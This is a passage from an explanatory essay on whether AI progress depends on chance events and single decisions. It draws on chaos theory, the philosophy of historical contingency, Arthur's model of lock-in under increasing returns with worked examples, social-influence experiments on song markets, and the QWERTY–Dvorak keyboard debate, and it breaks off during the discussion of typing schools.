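# How much the course of AI development depends on chance events and single decisions

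## What it means for AI progress to depend on small events

Many events in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) could easily have gone differently, such as a conversation that led to a new company or a decision to publish a method that a firm might have kept secret. Historians call an event contingent if a different outcome was well within reach given the broad conditions of its time. People who study AI disagree about whether a handful of contingent events set the course of the technology or such events changed little besides names and dates. The answer matters for how much people can steer AI and how far ahead they can forecast it.

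OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. If its founders had never agreed to start it, what would be different today?

The claim that AI progress depends on small events can be about when a capability arrives, what form it takes, or who controls it. If small events had gone differently, chatbots as able as today's might have arrived three years later, or in the same month. The leading systems might still be large networks trained on text and opened to the public through a chat window, or they might be something else. The list of leading companies could hardly be the same, since the founders of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, came from OpenAI.

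A single event can affect timing, form and control to different degrees. If Google, instead of OpenAI, had released much the same chatbot six months after ChatGPT's actual release date, timing would have changed a little, form not at all, and control a great deal. So someone who says that OpenAI changed everything may be right about control, even if someone who says that it would all have happened anyway is right about form.

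### What becomes of a small disturbance

The best-known account of how small differences grow into large ones comes from meteorology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted to know whether very-long-range weather forecasts were possible, and studied a drastically simplified model of a layer of fluid heated from below. It has three equations:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

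dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Nothing in the equations is random. X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ and b, which describe the fluid and the shape of the flow, to 10 and 8/3. The number r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which the fluid starts to circulate.

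With r at 28 the circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a repeating pattern. Lorenz noticed that each peak in Z all but determined the next peak, and replaced the relation between them with a simple rule. Take a number between 0 and 1. If it is below one half, double it; if it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Two starting numbers that differ by a tiny amount ε differ by 2ε after one step, by 4ε after two, and by 2^k·ε after k steps. A gap of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range in about twenty steps. The usual way to write growth of this sort is

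δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the difference at the start, δ(t) is the difference after a time t, e is the constant 2.718…, and λ is the rate at which differences grow. For the doubling rule λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 per step. A system with a positive λ has sensitive dependence: tiny differences at the start grow into large differences later. The break shot in a game of pool is a familiar example, since a hair's breadth in the angle of the cue leaves the balls in quite different places.

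Even with sensitive dependence, only some outcomes are possible. The variables in Lorenz's model never leave a bounded region, so two histories can drift only so far apart, and the law holds only while the difference between them is small. Lorenz also observed that the statistics of a turbulent flow are often regular even when its details are not. For example, nobody can predict years ahead whether it will rain in London on a given day in March, but we can predict that March will be colder than July.

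In a system as sensitive to small events as the weather, a small act may matter enormously, but the person who performs it cannot know whether it will help cause the outcome they want or help prevent it. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical paper on the butterfly effect, quotes Lorenz's remark in a 1972 talk that if a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, they can equally well help prevent one.

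When the heating in Lorenz's equations is weak enough that r is below 1, any motion dies away and the fluid comes to rest. This is a robust process, meaning that disturbances shrink and the system ends in the same state wherever it began. For example, a cup of tea cools to room temperature whether it starts at 80 degrees or at 90.

With r between 1 and 24.74, the fluid has two steady circulations, one in each direction, and a small disturbance to either fades. A nudge at the start can set the direction in which the fluid keeps turning long after the nudge has gone. Economists call a similar pattern path dependence, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes, and not simply on current conditions. A path-dependent process has several possible results, and the order of early events selects among them, whereas a path-independent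 process has a single result that one could predict from the fundamentals. For example, a country could drive on either side of the road, but once everyone has adopted one side, nobody gains by switching alone.

In the economy, path dependence usually comes from increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how increasing returns magnify the effects of early chance events. The process can end in lock-in, where one option is so far ahead that ordinary choices no longer displace it.

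If AI development is sensitively dependent, small events go on mattering indefinitely, and a minor decision this year could matter as much as one in 2015. If it is path-dependent instead, they matter early or close to a tipping point, and much less after that. Nobody has written down equations for the AI industry, so no one can measure its λ. But Lorenz's model clarifies the possibilities and shows that the same system can be robust, path-dependent or chaotic as its conditions change.

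### Contingency as a matter of degree

Historians need a version of this idea that works without equations, and the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem offered one in *Historical contingency* (1997). She treats contingency and necessity as two ends of a scale, where an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

In *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, Virmajoki (2024) illustrates the account with the solar eclipse of 1919, when the astronomer Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the sun and confirmed Einstein's prediction of how far gravity bends light. Worse weather would have ruined the observation, so it was rather contingent. But physicists could still have measured the effect during a later eclipse, so the eventual measurement looks much less sensitive to that day's weather.

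Ben-Menahem's account distinguishes contingency from chance, and necessity from causation. These distinctions are easy to miss because people often hear "it could have gone otherwise" as a claim that the event had no sufficient cause. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, clarifies them by imagining two worlds in which every state of affairs fully determines the next. Histories that begin close together diverge in the first world and converge in the second. Outcomes are therefore contingent only in the first, although every event in both worlds is fully caused.

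Bouterse also explains what "could have" means in such a world. If we know only that assassins attacked Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, we cannot rule out that he lived, and in that sense his survival was historically possible. One can therefore debate whether the founding of OpenAI was contingent without first settling whether its founders had free will.

The more specifically an event is described, the less inevitable it looks. Mykola Bakaiev, in a master's thesis on historical counterfactuals, points out that a war between the European powers that began on exactly 28 July 1914 had far fewer possible causes than a war between them at some time early in the century. Similarly, ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was surely contingent, but the appearance of some popular chatbot by 2030 seems less so.

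Bakaiev also discusses backup causes. Six assassins were ready in Sarajevo, and Gavrilo Princip shot the archduke only after earlier attempts had failed. If Princip had stayed at home, one of the others might have killed him. Rival laboratories may be backups for OpenAI in the same way. Such backups make an outcome harder to prevent but do not guarantee it, since, as Bakaiev notes, all six assassins could have failed.

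*Historical Necessity* (Northcott 2026) concludes that necessity is always relative, and that it belongs to historical explanations and not to history itself. *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (Ben-Menahem 2016) grants that claims about what might have been depend on the description they use, but holds that they are still objective and that evidence can count for or against them. In practice, both views imply that we can't answer "Was modern AI inevitable?" without specifying which outcome is at issue, how precisely it is described, and what range of changed conditions we are considering. Otherwise, either side can win the argument by choosing its description, since almost any outcome is inevitable if it is described vaguely enough and given enough time.

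Not everyone accepts that inevitability comes in degrees. An abstract for the AAP (2026) philosophy conference proposes that an event became inevitable once a full set of sufficient causes was in place, which would give a firm yes or no. Applying this definition takes more knowledge than placing an event on a scale of sensitivity, because one would have to know which combinations of conditions always produce an event of the relevant type. It is hard to see how anyone could find that out from only one history of AI.

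### Counterfactual delay

The sensitivity of timing to an event is naturally measured in years. The counterfactual delay of an event is how much later something would have happened if the event had not occurred. If a chatbot like ChatGPT would have reached the public in May 2024 without OpenAI, then OpenAI's existence brought it forward by eighteen months. A delay of zero means the event made no difference to timing, and a negative delay means the event made the outcome happen later.

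One of the two dates in this subtraction is always missing because, as Virmajoki says, we cannot by definition have direct evidence of how things would have developed had something been different. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as a parlour game. Virmajoki replies that anyone who offers a causal explanation is already speculating in this way. Saying that OpenAI sped up AI means saying that AI would have moved more slowly without it, so a historian who refuses to consider the second claim cannot justify making the first.

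A subtler difficulty is deciding what would have happened in place of the missing event. Eddington's Quaker faith gave him an unusual motive to promote the work of Einstein, a pacifist in Germany, just after the First World War. If Eddington had not been a Quaker, he might have belonged to another church or lost his faith in humanity, and Virmajoki observes that these alternatives lead to vastly different outcomes. Supposing that OpenAI had never existed is just as vague. Its founders might have stayed in their old jobs, started a similar laboratory in 2017, or given the money to a university, and each alternative implies a different delay.

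Virmajoki's remedy, borrowed from the philosopher James Woodward, is to specify the change exactly, alter nothing else, and work out the consequences. The change need not have been likely. The economic historian Robert Fogel did something close to this in 1964, when he modelled the American economy without railways and concluded that little would have been different. Fogel had economic theory and data from the period. Researchers studying AI's development have much less to work with, and rely on indirect signs such as multiple discovery, in which two or more groups make the same finding independently. If a second group was about to publish, losing the first would probably have caused only a short delay.

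### Compute, and the two opposed claims

Many arguments about the timing of AI progress depend on computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a company uses four times as much training compute, and better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute has risen eightfold. Chance seems to affect training compute and algorithmic progress differently. Training compute depends on chip factories and the budgets of many firms, so the loss of any one laboratory might barely affect it. Algorithmic progress could depend on a single idea, unless several people were about to have it.

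Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and form whatever individuals choose. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of it in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. They expect AI systems that replace human workers entirely, because they think such systems will be more useful than tools that only assist.

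In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers them point by point. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but argues that people at a given level of technology still choose what to build first. AI is one of his examples. Google chose to publish the transformer, the network design behind most current language models; wealthy donors chose to fund OpenAI without expecting a return; and OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT. Drago thinks these choices accelerated the field well before doing so made economic sense, and brought general machine intelligence decades closer.

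The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are partly discussing different outcomes. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hasten or delay a technology. Their thesis is about the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take, while Drago's examples from AI are mostly about timing. The two sides do disagree about form, since Drago thinks that AI built to assist people could compete with AI built to replace them. They also disagree about how long the delays can be. If one decision can move a technology by decades, then "only delay" is a large concession, because decades can span whole careers and several governments. Neither side says much about who controls the technology, which is odd in the determinists' case. If much the same systems are coming whatever anyone does, then who builds them first may be the most important thing that a single decision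 can still change.

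## How increasing returns turn early chance into a lasting outcome

Economists knew long before Arthur that increasing returns can leave a market with several possible winners. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several firms all had increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but he couldn't work out which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compared such a market to a pencil balanced on its point, and built a model simple enough to trace how the market tips toward one winner. Mainstream economists did not welcome the paper. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote it, says that publishing it took six years and 14 rewrites.

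### A queue of buyers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each on the day their old machine wears out, so nobody can wait. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, naturally prefer B. Each buyer knows exactly what A and B offer on the day, takes whichever pays more, and keeps it. The payoffs depend on how many earlier buyers chose each technology, because use brings experience and experience leads to better versions:

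| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B. An R-type gets a_R from A if nobody has adopted it yet, and each earlier adoption adds r. R-types naturally prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, and S-types naturally prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, diminishing if they are negative, and constant if they are zero.

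Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except when each machine will wear out. To this observer, the next buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur defines "historical small events" as events or conditions outside the observer's knowledge, so chance in the model reflects the observer's lack of information.

When does an R-type give up on A? B pays more once b_R + r·n_B exceeds a_R + r·n_A. With increasing returns, we can rearrange this as

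n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r

The left side is B's lead. The right side is the number of adoptions needed to outweigh the R-type's natural preference for A, which is that preference divided by the value of one extra adoption. Similarly, an S-type chooses A over B once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s.

Until the lead reaches one of these switching points, each R-type buyer adds one to A's lead and each S-type buyer subtracts one. The lead is therefore a random walk, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. If A's lead passes the S-types' switching point, both types buy A, and each purchase widens the lead, so no later buyer has a reason to choose B. Each switching point is an absorbing barrier, meaning that the walk ends there. A random walk between two absorbing barriers eventually reaches one of them with probability one, so one technology ends up taking every new sale.

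Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the good dam sites first. If r and s are negative, buyers avoid whichever technology is too far ahead, which pushes the lead back towards zero. The barriers are now reflecting, so the lead stays within a fixed band. As total sales grow, each technology's share of the market therefore approaches one half, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

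With constant returns there are no barriers, but the effect of chance on market share still fades as adoptions accumulate. If d is A's lead and n is the total number of adoptions, A's market share is 1/2 + d/(2n). The typical size of d grows only as the square root of n. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. In this model, then, history matters only when randomness is combined with increasing returns.

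### How much one buyer matters

Puffert gives a numerical version of the model. Before anyone has adopted either technology, an R-type gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and an S-type gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff for everybody, so the switching points are at a lead of (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20 adoptions for either technology. If 80 people have adopted A and 60 have adopted B, an S-type gets 16 from either. After one more sale of A, everybody prefers A. For simplicity, we can treat a lead of exactly 20 as the barrier.

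Let p(k) be the probability that A wins when it leads by k. The next buyer is equally likely to move the lead to k + 1 or to k − 1, so

p(k) = ½·p(k + 1) + ½·p(k − 1)

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that p rises in a straight line. It is 0 when B leads by 20 and 1 when A leads by 20, so

p(k) = (20 + k)/40

The expected time to lock-in comes from a similar equation. If T(k) is the average number of adoptions remaining before lock-in, then T(k) = 1 + ½·T(k + 1) + ½·T(k − 1), with T equal to 0 at both barriers. The solution is T(k) = 400 − k², so lock-in from a level start takes 400 adoptions on average, though it can happen in as few as 20.

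Suppose the first buyer was an R-type, but would have been an S-type if one machine had lasted another week. After one sale the lead would have been −1 instead of +1, and A's chance of winning would have been 19/40 (47.5%) instead of 21/40 (52.5%). If all later buyers arrive in the same order, changing the first buyer's type leaves the winner unchanged in 19 histories out of 20. A single event therefore rarely decides the outcome, although such events together determine it entirely.

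Because p is a straight line, replacing the first buyer with the other type shifts the odds by 5 points, the same as replacing any later buyer before lock-in. Replacing a buyer after lock-in doesn't change the odds. Early events matter in this model because they are certain to come before lock-in, not because their effects have longer to grow. Two histories that differ in one early buyer stay exactly two adoptions apart until one of them reaches a barrier, whereas in Lorenz's weather the gap would keep doubling. More generally, Paul David, the economic historian who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, rejects the coupling of path dependence with chaos as simply incorrect in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000).

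The 5-point figure depends on how far apart the barriers are. If they are at a lead of D, replacing one buyer shifts the odds by 1/D, and lock-in takes D² adoptions on average. If each adoption added 0.5 to the payoff instead of 0.1, the barriers would be at 4, so one buyer would shift the odds by 25 points and lock-in would take about 16 adoptions. Even with the barriers at 20, a first customer who bought ten machines at once could shift the odds by 50 points by choosing B over A. A handful of firms buy most of the chips for training large AI models, so AI may resemble this case more than it resembles a market of small buyers.

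The even split between R-types and S-types also matters a lot. If one type is more common, the walk drifts in its favour. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix that treats the model as a version of the problem of gambler's ruin, gives a formula for this case. From a level start with barriers at 20, it reduces to

probability that A wins = 1/(1 + (q/p)^20)

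where p is now the fraction of R-types and q the fraction of S-types. If 51% of buyers are R-types, A wins 69% of the time. If 55% are, A wins 98% of the time. A fairly small majority is enough to make the result nearly inevitable, because hundreds of sales give the majority time to tell. But with barriers at 4, the same 55% majority gives A only a 69% chance. Chance therefore has most influence when the options are closely matched or when lock-in comes quickly.

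Early luck can change which technology wins, but not when buyers get a new machine, because they replace their old machines only when those wear out. If increasing returns work this way in AI, they are a reason to think that small events affect the form AI takes and who controls it, but a much weaker reason to think that small events affect when it is developed.

### Four properties, and a worse winner

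Arthur concludes that a market with increasing returns can lack four properties that economists usually expect, including predictability and ergodicity. An observer who knows all the payoffs can predict that a single technology will take over, but not which one. A process is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same final market shares. With diminishing returns, both properties hold because every sequence ends in an even split.

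A third is flexibility, which Arthur defines as whether an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can alter someone's choice at some later stage. In Puffert's example, suppose a government adds a subsidy of 0.2 to B before anyone has bought anything. R-types now switch to B when its lead passes 18, and S-types switch to A only when its lead passes 22. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%, so the subsidy has about the same effect as changing one buyer's choice. If A already leads by 50, however, even S-types prefer it by 3, and the same subsidy has no effect. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset.

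The fourth is efficiency. Puffert's first table can't show an inefficient outcome very clearly, because neither technology is better for everyone: if A wins, S-types lose out and R-types are happy. Arthur used a second table for this, in which all buyers are alike and B improves three times as fast as A:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
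| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B is worth 4, so the buyer takes A. This makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so every later buyer takes A too. Nobody discovers that B would have caught up after 30 adoptions, and after 90 would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A.

Luck plays no part in this second example, because the buyers are identical and A wins in whatever order they arrive. The outcome is bad anyway, whereas in the first table chance decided the outcome without making it bad. So when someone argues that AI has taken a wrong turn, evidence that a better approach existed doesn't by itself show that the field could easily have chosen it.

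Arthur did not think every market works like this. If the two technologies' gains from adoption run out at different levels, returns become roughly constant and both can survive. He also described how ring and mule cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. He left open the empirical question of how much of the real economy has the properties he derived.

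### The objection from foresight and ownership

The buyers in Arthur's second table end up with a worse outcome that anyone who had seen the table could have avoided. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) ask why nobody in the market has that information, or why anyone who has it doesn't use it. They had already argued with David over the QWERTY keyboard, and in this paper they challenged the theory.

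Liebowitz and Margolis start with the case in which a buyer's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt the technology, as with a telephone network. If buyers know the whole table and expect more than thirty adoptions, they can all see that B will be better. Liebowitz and Margolis correctly point out that everyone choosing B is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody could gain by changing their choice alone. But everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium, because a lone buyer of B would get far less than the crowd. Each buyer therefore has to know the table and expect the others to act on it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse.

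In the other case, the one Arthur had in mind, a buyer's payoff depends only on how many people bought earlier. Liebowitz and Margolis object that everybody would then want to go last. In Arthur's model they can't wait, because their machines wear out and they have to buy when their turn comes. But few real buyers are under that much pressure, and if they can wait, something has to persuade the first ones to buy.

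Liebowitz and Margolis think ownership can do this, because the owner of technology B can pay early buyers to choose it and charge later ones to use it. In the table, the first buyer needs a subsidy of 6, the difference between A's payoff of 10 and B's payoff of 4. The next needs 5.7, and the subsidy keeps falling by 0.3 until B has been adopted 20 times, when its payoff reaches 10 and matches that of an unused A. The subsidies add up to 63. After that B is the better product, and the owner could recover the whole 63 from roughly the next twenty buyers.

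If A has an owner too, the two owners can bid against each other. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with two cities competing for firms, where landowners stand in for technology owners. They calculate that with 100 firms expected, a single landowner in city A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements, and one in city B up to 2,090. Adding up the table firm by firm gives 1,495 and 1,885, so the gap is narrower than they state, but B's owner can still outbid A's. Arthur had excluded such bidding by assuming that the technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can set their price or promote them.

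So the dispute is partly about which technologies have owners. Much of AI research produces general methods that anyone can read about and copy, and these usually have no owner. The chips and the largest models do have owners, as a patented machine does.

Liebowitz and Margolis also sort path dependence into three degrees:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is someone who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
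- In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In the third degree, the outcome is worse and people could have avoided it, because some feasible arrangement for recognising and reaching the better one existed and they failed to use it.

They illustrate the degrees with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for video recorders. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, the outcome was first-degree. If Beta was better but this only became clear later, it was second-degree. If most buyers preferred Beta at the time but didn't know that the others did too, it was third-degree. They believe that none of the stories about Beta's superiority is true, and that VHS won because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings. They think that only the third degree contradicts standard economics, and that it must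 be rare because anyone who notices such a mistake can make money by correcting it.

David replies that this classification addresses a different question from his. He regards path dependence as a property of a process, whether or not its result is efficient, and the first two degrees don't distinguish processes that have this property from those that lack it. He finds the third degree incoherent because it describes people who stay put although they all know they would gain by moving, even after paying every cost of the move. Rational people in that position would soon move.

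David uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a region it can't leave without some outside shock. That region may be the best one available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets. Even if people pay to escape a bad one, David counts that expense among the costs of the early events.

Puffert accepts more of the criticism. He agrees that forward-looking owners try to steer these contests, but he thinks they usually lack the foresight to do it well, especially when a technology is new and its market untested. In the second table, A might win because its suppliers and buyers all wrongly expect it to stay ahead. He adds that path dependence also determines which firms profit, which the three degrees do not cover.

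I find it hard to see the critics' argument as a case against contingency.

Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, small events could still matter a great deal. Their argument limits how bad an outcome can be, given what people knew at the time. When several technologies looked equally promising, luck could determine which one won and who got rich from it.

### The same market, run eight times

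In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of a small market side by side, a comparison that real history doesn't allow. The market was a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars, and download the ones they wanted. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with teenagers.

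In each experiment, Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors, about 1,400 people, to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds showed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

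The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where people couldn't see anyone else's choices. For each song, they then averaged the differences in its share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If quality alone determined a song's success, these differences would be close to zero.

A world had only about 17 downloads per song in the first experiment and 21 in the second, so some differences between worlds would have appeared even if participants had not influenced one another. The researchers therefore split the independent group randomly into two halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves each time. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. Popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were larger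 in the second experiment. This comparison between experiments is less reliable than the others because 36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

Quality limited how much luck could affect a song's success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of songs of middling quality were the hardest to predict. This resembles Arthur's model with unequal numbers of R-types and S-types, where a technology with a clear advantage nearly always wins and chance decides close contests.

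A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), tested whether a false lead could sustain itself. The researchers inverted the popularity ranking of the songs and showed it to new visitors. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity.

The better songs might all have recovered if the experiment had run longer. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the song experiments and found that the gaps between quality and popularity had shrunk considerably and were still shrinking when the trials ended. He then ran his own experiment with longer sequences of choices, again giving the worse options a head start, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

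Van de Rijt explains this by arguing that a worse option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose A, the worse option, over B on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick A. If the next group settles halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the following group will choose it. Although people follow the crowd at every step, A eventually loses its lead, so the early accident only delays B's success.

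Van de Rijt restricts his argument to cases where being unpopular doesn't make an option less valuable, and he names technological complementarity as an exception. A song sounds the same however many people have downloaded it, whereas the machines in Arthur's model get better with use. Once A's lead passes the barrier in that model, the next buyer is certain to choose A, which easily meets van de Rijt's condition for a lasting lead. An AI method that is merely fashionable should therefore lose its lead to a better one in time, but it may keep that lead for much longer if researchers have also built their software, chips and skills around it.

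## What keyboards, railway gauges and reactors show about lock-in

The typewriter keyboard is the best-known case of people building machines and skills around a technology that had an early lead. Most English-language keyboards still have the QWERTY layout, named after the first six letters of its top row. The Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes and his partner James Densmore worked out the layout in the early 1870s. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether it persists only because of its history.

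### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault. In Sholes's machine, each key swung a metal arm, called a typebar, up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the print. If a typebar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would clash less often. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873, but the machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David thinks the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

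Rivals soon offered typewriters without typebars to jam. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers taught from the start on Remington's layout. He names three conditions that then produced lock-in:

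- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter is worth more to an office if it can hire typists who know the layout, and a layout is worth more to typists if many offices have it.
- Economies of scale: the cost of using a layout, including the cost of finding and teaching typists, falls as the layout spreads.
- Quasi-irreversibility of investment: a typist who has learned one layout can't cheaply swap it for another.

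Densmore had experienced the last of these himself when he tried a new version of the keyboard in November 1872. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes a letter in which he wrote, "I had to unlearn as well as learn."

Changing the machines was much easier than retraining the typists. A manufacturer could fit a different keyboard at little cost, so makers who wanted more customers adapted their machines to suit existing typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

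To show how early choices add up, David compares typists choosing a layout to draws from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and you return each ball you draw along with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one red draw and to 3/4 after two. The share of red balls in this urn eventually settles, but it can settle at any level. With stronger increasing returns, one colour takes over almost entirely, as one technology does in Arthur's model.

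David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited a rival layout that August Dvorak and William Dealey patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

### The Navy test and the government test

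In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument for *Reason* magazine, they describe searching for the Navy report in the Library of Congress, the National Archives and the Navy's own library before tracing a copy to an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

The report describes a 1944 test in which 14 Navy typists, who averaged 32 words a minute on QWERTY, retrained on Dvorak for two hours a day. They took an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout. After 83 hours they averaged 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, practised on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

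Liebowitz and Margolis found several faults in this comparison. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard, so they might have improved a lot with practice on any keyboard. The report gives no such scores for the QWERTY group and doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. It also measures the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which counts some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Doubling that group's 28% gain gives 56%, still short of the Dvorak group's 75%, but averaging the last four tests hid a further gain of unknown size.

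Dvorak also had a stake in the result. He held the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. A later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had conducted the test himself.

Strong ran the second important test, for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys equipment for the US government. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. He then gave them more Dvorak training while ten equally skilled typists trained on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. According to the Library of Congress' *There'll always be a Q-W-E-R-T-Y*, the government decided to keep QWERTY in 1956, within months of announcing the experiment.

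Strong's design was better than the Navy's because he matched the groups and gave both extra training. But he had only 20 typists, and all of them had learned QWERTY first. His result is good evidence about whether an office should retrain its staff, but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn or the industry should have chosen in 1890.

Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are mostly small. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained at most 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours on Dvorak. Neither study had a group that spent the same time practising on QWERTY. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher concluded that experts had no good reason to switch to Dvorak, although Norman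 later put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%.

Few typists would switch for such a small advantage because it takes so long to make up the time spent retraining. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster. The typist then gains one hour for every 20 hours of typing, and needs 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time typing, to recover the 100 hours. If the gain is 2%, it takes 5,000 hours. If Strong was right and there is no gain, the typist never recovers them.

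The Navy's ten-day figure therefore deserves no weight, and Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that switching would cost more than it is worth. But this doesn't refute David's claim that history matters. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that even an advantage of 2% to 6% should normally let a product beat its rivals, unless something blocks its adoption. A beginner has nothing to unlearn, so a layout that was 5% faster would be the better choice if offices had both, but beginners choose QWERTY because that is what offices have.

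### The unanswered point about typing schools

Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed a popular story about how QWERTY won. In July 1888 Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer, beat Louis Taub in a typing contest in Cincinnati. McGurrin had memorised a QWERTY keyboard, while Taub hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. In the popular story, McGurrin was the world's only touch typist and his victory made QWERTY the standard.

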